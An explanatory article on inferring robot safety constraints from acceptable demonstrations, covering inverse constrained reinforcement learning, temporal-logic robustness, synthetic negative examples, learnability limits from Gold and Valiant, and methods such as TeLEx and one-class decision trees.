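# Learning safety constraints from acceptable behaviour and synthetic violations

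## Inferring safety rules from behaviour that never breaks them

Constraint learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics and machine learning that tries to infer, from recordings alone, which safety rules a competent operator was following. The recordings, called demonstrations, may show drivers joining a motorway or people steering a wheeled robot through a crowd by remote control. The operator behaves acceptably throughout each recording, but nobody has written down what made the behaviour acceptable. A learning program proposes a rule that fits the recordings, and engineers can then require another machine to follow it.

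Engineers infer safety rules from behaviour because many rules are hard to write by hand. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the gap between cars during a motorway merge. Drivers can safely close up when traffic is dense and slow, but they need more room when it is fast or the weather is bad. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that experts may be unable to state such a rule because it is part of their skill.

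A machine trained to copy an expert directly, without learning a rule, makes small errors that carry it into situations no recording covers, where the errors compound. Its behaviour is also hard to inspect, so Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, look for a rule that a person can read and check before a car uses it.

### States, rewards and constraints

The field borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of a robot and of the people near it. An action is what the robot does next. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a policy is the recipe that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The reward r(s,a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s. Together with the probabilities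 of moving from one state to the next, these pieces form a Markov decision process. The learner's task in it is to find the policy with the highest expected total of

r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a hard constraint, which requires c(s,a) ≤ 0 at every step with probability 1. A soft constraint limits only the expected total cost, so a policy may enter a very costly state if it does so rarely enough to keep the expected total within the limit.

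Ordinary constrained learning looks for a good policy under known constraints. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead infers the constraints from a known reward and demonstrations by an expert who collected as much of that reward as the constraints allowed.

A large enough penalty in the reward can keep a robot out of trouble without a separate constraint, but a penalty that explains an expert's behaviour in one setting may be too small in another. Liu and colleagues show this with a small calculation. Suppose the shortest path to a goal earns 10 and runs through a certain state, while a detour around that state earns 9. The expert always takes the detour. A learner can explain this choice either by forbidding the state or by attaching a penalty of, say, 1.5 to it, which lowers the shortest path's reward to 8.5. If the detour earns only 8 in a new setting, the learner with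 the penalty goes through the state because that path still earns 8.5, while the learner with the constraint takes the detour.

So a constraint still applies after a change of reward that may make a penalty ineffective. Whether that is an advantage depends on why the expert took the detour. If the expert was avoiding a pedestrian crossing with people on it, a constraint is the right thing to infer. If the expert merely disliked the bumpy road there, a penalty is more accurate, and a constraint will keep sending robots on needless detours.

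### Why the recordings contain no violations

A learner could settle such questions quickly if it had examples of people breaking the rule, but ordinary recordings rarely contain any because competent operators seldom break the rules. Baert and colleagues therefore treat their expert data as containing only acceptable examples.

Collecting violations on purpose is worse. Many ICRL methods let a half-trained policy explore, and it may do what the unknown rule forbids. This is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on a real pavement. Other methods avoid exploration by learning from a fixed dataset, but Zhang and colleagues object that the leading one still needs recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint, and someone had to run those policies to make the recordings.

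Even a large archive of past operation does not help much, because its entries are unlabelled. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026), a robot-planning system, starts from logs in which every trace counts as acceptable. It has no marked violations, no ranked pairs of runs, and no written version of the norms. These are one-class data, whereas most programs that learn to classify things or induce rules need examples of two classes.

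Assuming that every recording is acceptable is a simplification, because human operators do cut corners. Baert and colleagues tested the effect of bad recordings in a toy navigation task where part of the map was off limits. They scored the forbidden region their method learned by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered, so 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.86 with clean demonstrations, and fell to 0.81, 0.67 and 0.40 when 10%, 20% and 30% of the trajectories came from agents that ignored the rule. They conclude that the method copes with up to 20% of bad recordings, which seems optimistic given the drop to 0.67 at that level.

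### One robot, four recordings

Suppose an operator steers a robot past people on four occasions. In the four recordings, the smallest clearances (distances between the robot and the nearest person) are 0.5 m, 0.6 m, 0.8 m and 1.0 m. It is difficult to tell from these recordings what rule the operator was following.

"Anything goes" fits all four recordings. So does "keep at least 0.5 m away". So does "follow one of these four paths exactly and never do anything else". The candidates part company only on paths that nobody recorded:

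| New path | Anything goes | At least 0.5 m | Only these four paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a person at 0.3 m | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Takes a new route, never closer than 0.7 m | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

A robot that follows the most permissive rule will brush past people, and one that follows the strictest rule cannot cross a room whose furniture has moved. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the same two failures in learned policies. Some policies lead to highly rewarded states whose safety is unknown, while others avoid every state and action missing from the demonstrations.

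More recordings of the same kind could rule out some candidate rules but would not remove the ambiguity. A fifth pass at 0.45 m would refute "at least 0.5 m", but no number of acceptable passes can refute "anything goes", a limit formalised in learnability theory. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason and illustrate it with a grid in which three forbidden regions each explain the same expert path. Choosing between rules therefore requires something besides the demonstrations, which may be a preference for one sort of rule over another or evidence about what the operator avoided.

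### Scoring a path against a rule

Candidate rules must be in a form a program can compute with before it can compare them. Much of the work on readable rules uses Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. Each of these quantities is called a signal, and has a value at each moment of the trajectory. Clearance and speed are examples. The simplest STL formula compares a signal with a threshold. Larger formulas combine simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not", or add a time condition, mainly "always" or "eventually", which can be limited to a time window. For example, "Clearance is always at least 0.5 m" is a complete STL formula.

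STL shows whether a path satisfies a formula and also measures how far the path is from the borderline. This measure, called robustness, is positive when the path satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), a software library for these calculations, calculates robustness from the parts of the formula. For a threshold statement, robustness is the signal minus the threshold. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over time, because one bad moment is enough to break the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

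For "clearance is always at least c", where c is now simply a distance in metres, this gives

robustness = (minimum clearance along the path) − c.

The four recordings then score as follows, in metres, under three choices of c:

| Minimum clearance | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1.0 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

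A threshold of 0.7 m is too strict because it would classify two acceptable recordings as violations. With a threshold of 0.5 m, the closest pass scores exactly zero because its distance equals the threshold. Conventions differ on whether a score of zero satisfies the rule. Kapoor and colleagues require the signal to exceed the threshold, while Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, also accept equality. If the rule is "at least 0.5 m", equality must satisfy it.

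Every score in the table rises as c falls. A program that only maximised robustness on the demonstrations would therefore keep lowering c until the rule forbade nothing, so the search also needs something to keep c from falling too far.

Robustness also ignores how long a violation lasts. Because "always" takes the value at the worst moment, a robot that gets as close as 0.4 m to someone for an instant scores the same −0.1 under the 0.5 m rule as one that follows somebody at 0.4 m for a full minute. Tumova and colleagues mention a temporal version of robustness, which measures how much delay or advance a formula tolerates, but the table uses the spatial version.

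Rules learned from real recordings are much like the toy one, but longer. Nukapotula and colleagues used recordings of people driving robots along pavements by remote control to learn a rule with 17 "always" clauses joined by "and". One clause requires a clearance of at least 0.48 m. Another requires 0.6 m unless the robot counts three or more people around it, an exception for crowds that a single threshold could not express. The program can only learn rules about the signals it is given, so it could not learn that clause without a count of people.

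### From recordings to an enforced rule

The methods differ a good deal in detail, but those that manufacture the missing violations broadly follow four steps.

1. Collect demonstrations and turn each into signals such as clearance and speed.
2. Make negatives. A synthetic negative is an artificial trajectory or state that the learner treats as a violation, although nobody has observed anyone commit it.
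3. Fit a rule that accepts the demonstrations and rejects the negatives. Baert and colleagues train a neural network whose weights translate into a logical formula, and Nukapotula and colleagues use evolutionary search, which alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the best.
4. Enforce the rule on a machine.

A shield often enforces the learned rule by checking the policy's actions before they reach the motors. In *EvoPlan* the shield predicts where each available action would lead over the next few steps. Suppose the policy picks an action whose predicted path comes within 0.3 m of a person. Under the 0.5 m rule its robustness is −0.2, so the shield blocks it and, in the simplest setting, substitutes the action with the highest robustness. The policy needs no retraining. But the shield enforces only the learned rule, so if the program has learned a minimum distance of 0.2 m, the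 shield will allow the same action.

ICRL methods tend to run steps two and three as a loop. Liu and colleagues illustrate this loop with a grid world. The learner first finds the best path without any constraints. The expert did not take that path, so the learner marks a region on it as forbidden. It then finds the best remaining path and repeats the process until its path matches the expert's.

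Most of the disagreement in this field concerns step two, and three answers to it are in play.

One option is to make no negatives and rely on a preference among the rules that fit, typically for the tightest. With the four recordings, the learner would choose 0.5 m, the largest threshold that accepts them all. TeLEx, which Nukapotula and colleagues use as a point of comparison, similarly fits the thresholds of STL formulas using acceptable examples and a measure of tightness. The tightest rule may be stricter than the real one, however. In the example, the operator's real limit may have been 0.4 m, and nobody happened to walk that close.

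Another approach derives the negative examples from the reward. If an operator was trying to arrive quickly but did not take a straight line past someone's elbow that would have saved three seconds, the learner treats that higher-reward path as evidence that something along it is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues compute such alternatives near the demonstrations, using a model of the robot's motion learned from the same recordings, so the robot never has to execute them. The inference requires a known reward and an operator who was good at obtaining it, because an operator who failed to notice the shortcut would produce the same recording as one who deliberately avoided it.

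The remaining answer is to alter the demonstrations. A program shifts the 0.5 m pass towards the person, or speeds it up, and labels the perturbed demonstration a violation. Nukapotula and colleagues do this with ten fixed procedures, and also ask a language model for one further alteration per recording, a model-written violation. They need no reward, and they tell the program only which direction of a signal is worse, not where the limit lies. However, an altered demonstration can be worse than the original and still be acceptable. If the program shifts the 1.0 m pass inwards until its clearance is 0.7 m, it labels that path a violation even though the path stays further from people than two of the four recordings the learner has to accept.

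## What acceptable examples alone can determine

No number of acceptable recordings can prove that some behaviour is forbidden. The general form of this limit comes from research on language learning, where a child hears sentences that belong to a language but seldom learns which ones do not. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold published the founding result in 1967. It applies to robots if we treat a path as a sentence and the set of allowed paths as a language.

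### Gold's theorem

In Gold's model, which Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, a learner receives an endless sequence of acceptable examples. They may come in any order and repeat, but every acceptable example appears at least once. After each one, the learner names a rule from a fixed family of candidates. It succeeds if it eventually names the correct rule and never changes its answer afterwards. A family is learnable if a single learner succeeds for every rule in it and every order of examples.

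Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a family from positive examples alone if the family contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Suppose a robot has infinitely many possible paths, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A family of this kind contains the rule that allows every path and, for each finite list of paths, the rule that allows only those.

The proof uses an adversary who chooses the recordings. The adversary shows path 1 repeatedly until the learner settles on "only path 1", then adds path 2 until it settles on "only paths 1 and 2", and so on. If the learner switches to "anything goes" after n different paths, the adversary repeats those n paths until the learner abandons that rule. If it never does, the true rule is "only these n paths" and the learner is permanently wrong. If the learner always abandons "anything goes", or never switches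 to it, the adversary eventually shows every path. The true rule is then "anything goes", and the learner never settles on it.

The proof also shows why acceptable examples alone cannot correct a learner that overgeneralises. A learner whose rule is too strict will eventually see an acceptable path that the rule forbids, but one whose rule is too permissive will see only paths that the rule already allows. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) treats this error as undetectable from acceptable examples. Johnson reports that a learner also given labelled violations can identify any language in the primitive recursive class, which includes all finite languages and many infinite ones.

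The theorem holds for every possible learner, including those with unlimited memory or a preference for simple rules. But Gold's standard is strict, because the learner must find exactly the right rule even when the examples come in a misleading order that no ordinary speaker would produce. Johnson concludes that the theorem has little bearing on real children. The same is largely true of robots, since operators do not arrange their recordings to mislead the learner. In other respects Gold's model is easier to learn from than an archive of recordings, because it contains no bad examples and guarantees that every acceptable path will eventually appear.

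### Families of rules that escape the limit

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a family of rules is learnable in Gold's sense exactly when each rule has a telltale, a finite set of examples that the rule allows but no strictly tighter rule in the family allows in full. Once a learner has seen the telltale, it can name the rule without risk of overgeneralising. Lange and colleagues add that if the learner is a computer program, some procedure must also be able to list the telltales. In the family of path lists, "anything goes" has no telltale, because any finite set of paths is also acceptable under the tighter rule "only these paths".

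Threshold rules of the form "clearance is always at least c", with c in whole centimetres, are much easier to learn. The telltale for c = 50 cm is a single path whose smallest clearance is exactly 50 cm, because every tighter threshold would forbid it. A learner that always names the smallest clearance it has seen will be right once it sees such a path.

Limiting the size of the rule can also help. If "only these paths" may list at most four paths, any five different paths become a telltale for "anything goes". More generally, Lange and colleagues show that if each example fits only finitely many rules in a basic family, rules that join up to k of them with "or" are also learnable, for any fixed k. Without a fixed k, learning can fail. Shinohara's *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful* similarly shows that capping the number of axioms makes rich classes of logic programs learnable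 from positive facts. So capping the length of a safety rule may make it learnable from acceptable examples, as well as keeping it readable.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set the more practical goal of learning in a reasonable number of steps. In his model, as Rivest summarises it, examples come at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the learner needs only a rule that is probably close to the correct one.

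Valiant showed that one class of rules, k-CNF, can be learned from acceptable examples. These rules use yes/no variables, such as "close" and "fast". A k-CNF rule joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins at most k variables or their negations with "or". For example, the clause "not close or not fast" forbids a robot to move fast when it is close to someone.

Valiant's algorithm starts with every possible clause, a rule so strict that nothing satisfies it, and deletes the clauses that each acceptable example breaks. After a slow pass close to a pedestrian, it deletes "not close". After a fast run along an empty pavement, it deletes "not fast". If the operator never drives fast near people, "not close or not fast" remains. Acceptable examples never break a clause of the true rule, so the algorithm keeps all of that rule's clauses, and the learned rule can be too strict but never too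 permissive.

With t variables, the bound in *A Theory of the Learnable* on the number of examples needed is at most

2h·((2t)ᵏ⁺¹ + ln h),

where 1/h is both the error the user will tolerate and the tolerated chance of exceeding it. For five variables, clauses of at most two terms and h = 10, this comes to about 20,000 examples. The bound is generous. Only 55 such clauses exist, and since each useful example deletes at least one, 55 can replace (2t)ᵏ⁺¹, which brings the figure down to about 1,150.

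To learn rules that join groups of "and" conditions with "or" and use no negations, Valiant's method needs both acceptable examples and an oracle that can judge examples the learner makes up. In robotics, that would mean asking the operator whether invented paths are acceptable.

Valiant's result is consistent with Gold's. A fixed list of yes/no variables allows only finitely many rules, and every finite family passes Angluin's test, so Valiant's addition was a guarantee on the number of examples needed. But the guarantee covers errors only in situations the operator gets into. If the operator never reverses the robot, every recording fits a rule against reversing, so the learner keeps that rule. The rule adds nothing to the measured error, even if reversing is perfectly safe.

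### Preferring the smallest rule

The threshold learner and the clause-deleting algorithm each choose the tightest rule in their family that allows every recording. TeLEx is also designed to find tight rules. Lange and colleagues call choosing the tightest rule the subset principle. It guards against overgeneralising, an error that later acceptable examples would not correct.

The principle depends on a well-chosen family of rules. If the family includes "only these four paths", that is the smallest rule, and the robot can do nothing new. There may also be several smallest rules. If a rule may limit either clearance or speed but not both, the tightest clearance limit and the tightest speed limit that fit the recordings can each allow behaviour that the other forbids. Lange and colleagues show that some families can be learned only by a learner that sometimes guesses too permissively.

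An assumption about sampling gives the principle a firmer basis. Suppose an operator whose limit is c passes people at distances spread evenly between c and 1 m. The probability density of any one allowed distance is then 1/(1 − c). A looser limit spreads the passes over a wider range, so it makes each observed pass less likely. For the four recordings at 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m, the likelihood is 1/(1 − c)⁴ as long as c is no greater than 0.5 m, and zero beyond that:

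| Limit c | Likelihood of the four recordings |
|---|---|
| 0 m ("anything goes") | 1 |
| 0.3 m | 4.2 |
| 0.4 m | 7.7 |
| 0.5 m | 16 |
| 0.6 m | 0 |

The smallest rule, a limit of 0.5 m, therefore fits best, although the recordings are only about twice as likely under it as under a limit of 0.4 m. With twenty recordings and still nothing below 0.5 m, they would be about 38 times as likely under the 0.5 m limit as under the 0.4 m limit, and more than a million times as likely as under no limit.

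Even when the assumption holds, the estimate tends to be too strict. For an operator with a true limit of 0.4 m, the closest pass among four recordings would average 0.52 m. The principle is also fragile, because a single careless pass at 0.2 m would lower the learned limit to 0.2 m, however many good recordings there were.

The assumption may be false. The operator may follow the middle of the pavement, which keeps every pass between 0.5 and 1.0 m whatever the limit is. The recordings are then equally likely under every limit up to 0.5 m, so they give no reason to prefer the tightest. The absence of close passes is evidence only if the operator would have made some had the rule allowed them.

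Researchers who study child language call this kind of inference indirect negative evidence. A child who expects a certain sort of sentence and never hears it may drop the rule that predicted it. Johnson accepts that this could keep a child from settling on too large a language, but points out that Gold's theorem still holds, because an acceptable example may take arbitrarily long to appear in Gold's sequences.

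### What a classifier learns from artificial negatives

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows what an ordinary classifier learns when trained to tell real examples from artificial negatives.

Let p(x) be the density of expert behaviour at a point x, which here is a clearance, and n(x) the density of the artificial negatives. Let s be the weight of the demonstrations in training, leaving 1 − s for the negatives. Among training examples near x, the share that comes from experts is

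s·p(x) / (s·p(x) + (1 − s)·n(x)).

The classifier with the fewest errors accepts x when this share is above one half. That happens when s·p(x) is greater than (1 − s)·n(x), or in other words when

p(x) > ρ·n(x), with ρ = (1 − s)/s.

The classifier accepts behaviour where the experts' density, p, exceeds a fixed multiple, ρ, of the negatives' density, n. With equal weights, ρ is 1, so it accepts behaviour where p is greater than n. The demonstrations determine only p. Whoever designs the negatives chooses n and ρ, and therefore much of the rule. Steinwart and colleagues state that these choices help define what counts as an anomaly.

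Suppose expert clearances are uniform between 0.5 and 1.0 m, which gives them a density of 2 in that range and 0 elsewhere. With equal weights, three sets of negatives lead to three different rules:

| Negatives uniform on | Their density | Below 0.25 m | 0.25–0.5 m | 0.5–0.6 m | 0.6–0.8 m | 0.8–1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 m | 1 | reject | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| 0–0.25 m | 4 | reject | undetermined | accept | accept | accept |
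| 0.6–0.8 m | 5 | undetermined | undetermined | accept | reject | accept |

Negatives spread over the whole range put the boundary at 0.5 m, where the experts stop. Half of these negatives have clearances that experts also use, so the supposed violations are a mixture, as in positive-unlabelled learning. The classifier still accepts those clearances because the experts' density there is 2 and the negatives' density is 1. But if the negatives carried more than twice the weight of the demonstrations, ρ would exceed 2 and the classifier would reject everything.

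Any threshold between 0.25 and 0.5 m perfectly separates negatives below 0.25 m from the demonstrations. Neither set has examples in that gap, so the data do not determine whether a pass at 0.3 m is acceptable. Steinwart and colleagues set the density ratio to zero where both densities are zero, which would reject the whole gap. This is a mathematical convention, and a trained classifier need not follow it.

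Training accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the rule. If all the synthetic negatives are below 0.25 m, a classifier can score perfectly while the limit remains uncertain by 25 cm. When the negatives cover the whole range, the best classifier finds the edge of expert behaviour but gets a quarter of the weighted training data wrong, because it accepts half the negatives.

Between 0.6 and 0.8 m, the negatives have a density of 5 and the expert passes a density of 2, so the classifier rejects every pass in that range, including 40% of all expert passes. Whether it accepts a pass at 0.1 m remains undetermined. A simpler rule that only sets a minimum clearance rejects even more expert passes, because the threshold with the lowest error is 0.8 m, which excludes 60% of them.

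Steinwart and colleagues conclude that artificial negatives are well justified if the sampling plan is suitable, and warn that other plans may perform badly. They tested the method on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, using 12 features and uniform negatives. At nearly all settings of ρ, its error was much lower than that of a standard method that learns from normal data alone. But they calculated that error using additional uniform negatives and no real intrusions, so the experiment shows that the method finds regions of unusual traffic but doesn't show whether it catches attacks. They also acknowledge that the comparison may penalise the standard method.

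Uniform negatives become less informative as the number of signals grows. Suppose experts stay within half the range of each of 12 independent signals. Only 12 in 4,096 uniform negatives, or 0.3%, would fall outside the experts' range on exactly one signal. Most would fall outside it on about six, so they would be easy to reject and give little information about where any single limit lies.

### Forbidden or merely pointless

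Even with ideal negatives, the density rule identifies only behaviour that is rare among experts, who may avoid something because it is forbidden or because it is pointless. An operator who never drives the robot within 0.3 m of a pedestrian may also never drive it in circles. The experts' density is zero for both behaviours, and a classifier trained with negatives for each will reject both.

How strongly a missing behaviour suggests a prohibition depends on how often the operator would do it if it were allowed. Suppose an unconstrained operator would use the pass at 0.3 m as a shortcut on half of all trips. The chance of four trips without it is then 1 in 16. If the shortcut is forbidden, its absence is certain, so the four recordings favour a prohibition by 16 to 1. If the same operator would drive in a circle on only one trip in a thousand, four trips without a circle have a probability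 of 99.6% even when circles are allowed, so the absence of circles is almost no evidence that they are forbidden.

These rates of one half and one in a thousand have to come from some knowledge of what the operator wanted, such as a reward that makes the shortcut attractive and the circle a waste of time, because the recordings do not contain them. Glen Chou's learnability analysis examines which forbidden states a learner can identify by reasoning from a known objective. Without such knowledge, a learner can still assume, as in Gold's model, that experts eventually do everything they are allowed to do, but it would then classify every pointless action as forbidden.

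The mistake may go unnoticed while the robot repeats the operator's task, because the robot has no more reason than the operator did to drive in circles or reverse. But if the task changes, a robot that learned "never reverse" from an operator who always had room to turn will get stuck in a dead end too narrow to turn around in.

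## The case for using no negatives

A synthetic negative is a guess about what the operator would have refused to do, but a learner trained on it treats that guess as an observation. Badly placed negatives can leave a limit undetermined or make the learner reject good driving. Researchers who use no negatives avoid both problems and can trace every number in the learned rule to something an operator did.

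Proponents of using no negatives also accept that their rules may be too strict. A rule that forbids something harmless slows the robot down, while one that allows something dangerous may injure somebody. More recordings of acceptable behaviour can also correct a rule that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient. If a learner has to err, it should therefore err towards allowing only behaviour close to what it has observed.

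### A range for each signal

The simplest method sets percentile bounds. For each recording, a program computes one number per signal, such as the smallest clearance or the highest speed. It then sorts each signal's numbers and places the limit at a chosen percentile. Placing the limit at the lowest recorded clearance gives 0.5 m again for the four passes in the earlier example. Placing it at the 5th percentile excludes the closest 5% of passes, so one careless pass at 0.2 m among a hundred good ones no longer determines the limit.

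When there are many signals, this protection causes the learned rule to reject much of the behaviour it was supposed to describe. If each of 12 independent signals has a limit that excludes 5% of recordings, only 54% of the recordings satisfy all 12 limits.

Separate limits can also be too loose, even when each stays close to its signal's recorded range. Suppose an operator slows the robot to a crawl to pass people at 0.5 m, and drives it at 2 m/s only when everyone is at least 3 m away. The limits "at least 0.5 m" and "at most 2 m/s" fit every recording, but they also allow the robot to pass someone at 0.5 m while moving at 2 m/s, a dangerous combination that no operator demonstrated.

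### TeLEx and the tightness score

A rule that links speed to clearance would close that gap. *TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, can fit such a rule if a person first writes a template, which is an STL formula with blanks for the unknown thresholds or time limits. The program then fills in the blanks.

One template is "after the car starts to turn, its speed falls to α or below within six seconds". In the recording, the speed falls to 8, so α = 8 fits exactly and has a robustness of 0. Maximising robustness would only loosen the rule. A program could instead minimise the absolute value of the robustness, but it might stop at α = 7.99, which the recording violates. The absolute value also has a sharp corner at zero, which hampers search methods that follow a slope.

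TeLEx therefore gives each threshold statement a tightness score,

1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r),

where r is the robustness and β, which is at least 1, controls how sharply the score peaks. The score is negative for a violation and zero at the threshold. It peaks just inside the allowed side and sinks back towards zero as the margin grows. "Always" takes the lowest score at any moment. The program then looks for the thresholds that make the lowest score across all recordings as high as possible.

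Suppose the clearances in the four recordings vary between 0.5 m and 3 m as the robot moves, and β is 10. The rule "clearance is always at least c" then scores as follows:

| Limit c | Lowest tightness score |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.28 |
| 0.3 m | 0.30 |
| 0.47 m | 0.32 |
| 0.5 m | 0 |
| 0.6 m | −0.72 |

Raising the limit improves the score of the moments with the most room, until the closest pass comes too near the limit. The best limit is about 0.47 m, slightly looser than the tightest possible rule. When a blank stands for a time limit, TeLEx multiplies the score by a factor that favours long windows for "always" and short ones for "eventually".

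Because the score is smooth, the search can follow its slope. On a test signal, this made TeLEx 30 to 100 times faster than a search without slopes, which could not finish within an hour once the template had more than 18 blanks. Jha and colleagues also ran TeLEx on 221 seconds of driving near San Francisco, recorded by the education company Udacity. It learned, for example, that the speed stays at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction. All the learned driving rules had a robustness below 0.005, which means they fit the recording closely. This close fit doesn't establish that 22.01 is a safe limit, since a more timid driver would have produced a lower one.

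Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, object that good templates require a domain expert, and that programs that work without templates often describe a smooth manoeuvre as a clumsy series of boxes. They propose storing the average path and the spread around it at each moment, which also requires only demonstrations. A deviation of 40 cm then counts more in a narrow passage, where people rarely stray that far, than in a wide corridor. But the result is a graded preference, so an engineer who needs a hard limit still has to decide how much deviation is too much.

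### One-class decision trees

A decision tree can find relevant combinations of signals without a template. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, describe every recorded state and action by a list of features, such as speed and distance to a hazard, and proceed as follows:

1. For each feature, estimate how densely the recorded values lie along its range.
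2. Divide the range into intervals around the peaks in density, and split the data on the feature that gives the cleanest division.
3. Repeat this inside each interval. The finished tree describes a set of boxes that contain the recorded behaviour.
4. Write the space outside the boxes as a formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of "and" groups joined by "or". Any state that satisfies one of the groups is a violation. Extra rules forbid values beyond the recorded minimum and maximum of each feature.
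5. Train a policy that incurs a cost of 1 for each violation.
6. Count how often the policy broke each group during training, and delete the groups that it almost never broke.

Baert and colleagues illustrate this with a square map on which experts travel from the lower left to the upper right, around a forbidden block. The tree finds two boxes, one along the bottom and one up the right-hand side. The full formula has six groups, and pruning leaves one, which forbids horizontal positions between 0.1 and 0.7 combined with vertical positions above 0.3. They reason that a policy seeking reward will keep trying a forbidden shortcut, so a rule it never breaks probably covers places with nothing to gain.

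They tested the method on four simulated tasks. A simple robot or a two-wheeled car had to reach a goal, or push a box to it, while avoiding hazards. The learner received 20 features, including 16 distance readings, and demonstrations from a policy trained with the true constraints. Averaged over ten runs, the policies trained with the learned rules scored as follows:

| Task | Reward | True cost |
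|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, reach goal | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Simple robot, push box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Car, push box | 0.5 | 24.6 |

These results came close to the demonstrator's reward and cost, while an earlier ICRL method failed to find a satisfactory policy. The costs are well above zero, so the demonstrator must have run into hazards too, and the learner was copying imperfect behaviour. The rewards for pushing are low partly because even the policy with the true constraints did poorly on that task. When Baert and colleagues varied the depth of the tree, deeper trees gave stricter formulas, which tended to lower the cost but risked lowering the reward by excluding valid behaviour the demonstrator had not shown.

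For a more realistic test, they used highD, a collection of vehicle movements recorded on German motorways. They trained agents on either 52 or 3,000 scenarios made from it, with features for speed, the distances to surrounding vehicles and the distances to the road edges. In their training curves, the agent with learned rules had fewer collisions and departures from the road than an agent without constraints or one with hand-designed penalties for both events. It also earned more reward. But nobody has a list of the rules the human drivers were following, so the experiment could not measure how many of those rules the agent broke.

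Some of the learned motorway rules are sensible, such as a minimum distance of 18.83 to the vehicles ahead and behind in the same lane. Others are doubtful. The formula forbids forward speeds below 20.67 or above 47.47, which is about 74 to 171 km/h if the data are in metres per second. A car that always obeyed the lower limit could not slow down for a traffic jam. Another clause pushes the car into the lane on its left when traffic there is sparse, and Baert and colleagues concede that this may not be desirable. Both rules survived pruning, but the formula is readable, so an engineer can at least find and delete them.

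### A convex set of safe policies

Baert and colleagues wrongly claim that their boxes form a convex set, in which every point on the straight line between two allowed points is also allowed. On their own map, the points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are both in the boxes, but the point halfway between them is in the forbidden block. The mistake matters because they draw on a safety guarantee that depends on convexity.

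*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the guarantee. It considers experts who share constraints but have different goals, such as drivers who turn left or right at a junction. The learner knows neither the goals nor the constraints. It describes each expert's policy by the expected total of each feature over a trip, with later moments discounted. The central assumption is that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features.

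For example, suppose one driver spends an average of 4 seconds per trip near pedestrians and none at high speed, while another spends none near pedestrians and 6 at high speed. A policy that imitates either driver with equal probability averages 2 seconds near pedestrians and 3 at high speed. If the hidden cost is the time near pedestrians plus half the time at high speed, the two drivers have costs of 4 and 3 and the mixed policy has a cost of 3.5, all within a limit of 4.

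The learner does not need to know those weights or the limit. For any weighted-sum cost J with limit ξ, and any mixing share λ between 0 and 1,

J(mixture) = λ·J(A) + (1 − λ)·J(B) ≤ λ·ξ + (1 − λ)·ξ = ξ.

The same reasoning covers any number of experts. The learner allows every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the experts' totals. These averages form a region called the convex hull, and the learner searches it for the policy that does best on a new reward. Rewards do not appear in the proof, so the experts may have any goals, and may even pursue them badly, as long as they are safe.

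Lindner and colleagues tested this on 10 × 10 grids with 100 random seeds, and the resulting policies were always safe. Methods that inferred rewards or penalties from the same demonstrations produced unsafe policies. In a simulated road junction, the learner needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the search found no workable policy in a small hull, the car defaulted to standing still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

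The guarantee covers only soft constraints, which still permit a rare dangerous trip. It also requires features that can express the real rule. A weighted sum of clearances cannot express "never closer than 0.5 m", so the designer would have to supply features such as the time spent in each distance band. Describing every state and action separately would avoid this problem, but Baert and colleagues point out that this works only when there are few states and actions.

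### Caution without a rule

Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, learns a policy that tends to avoid unfamiliar states, without trying to recover the constraint. It requires a known task reward and estimates Q-values, which are the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state.

SafeQIL uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrated behaviour. The higher this probability, the more the ordinary task reward counts towards the Q-value. In less familiar states, a penalty equal to the logarithm of the probability counts more. The penalty is about −0.7 at a probability of 50% and −4.6 at 1%. SafeQIL also discourages Q-values in unfamiliar states from exceeding the value of the closest demonstrated state, so that a large reward there does not outweigh the risk. If the robot leaves the familiar states, actions that lead back to them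 have higher Q-values.

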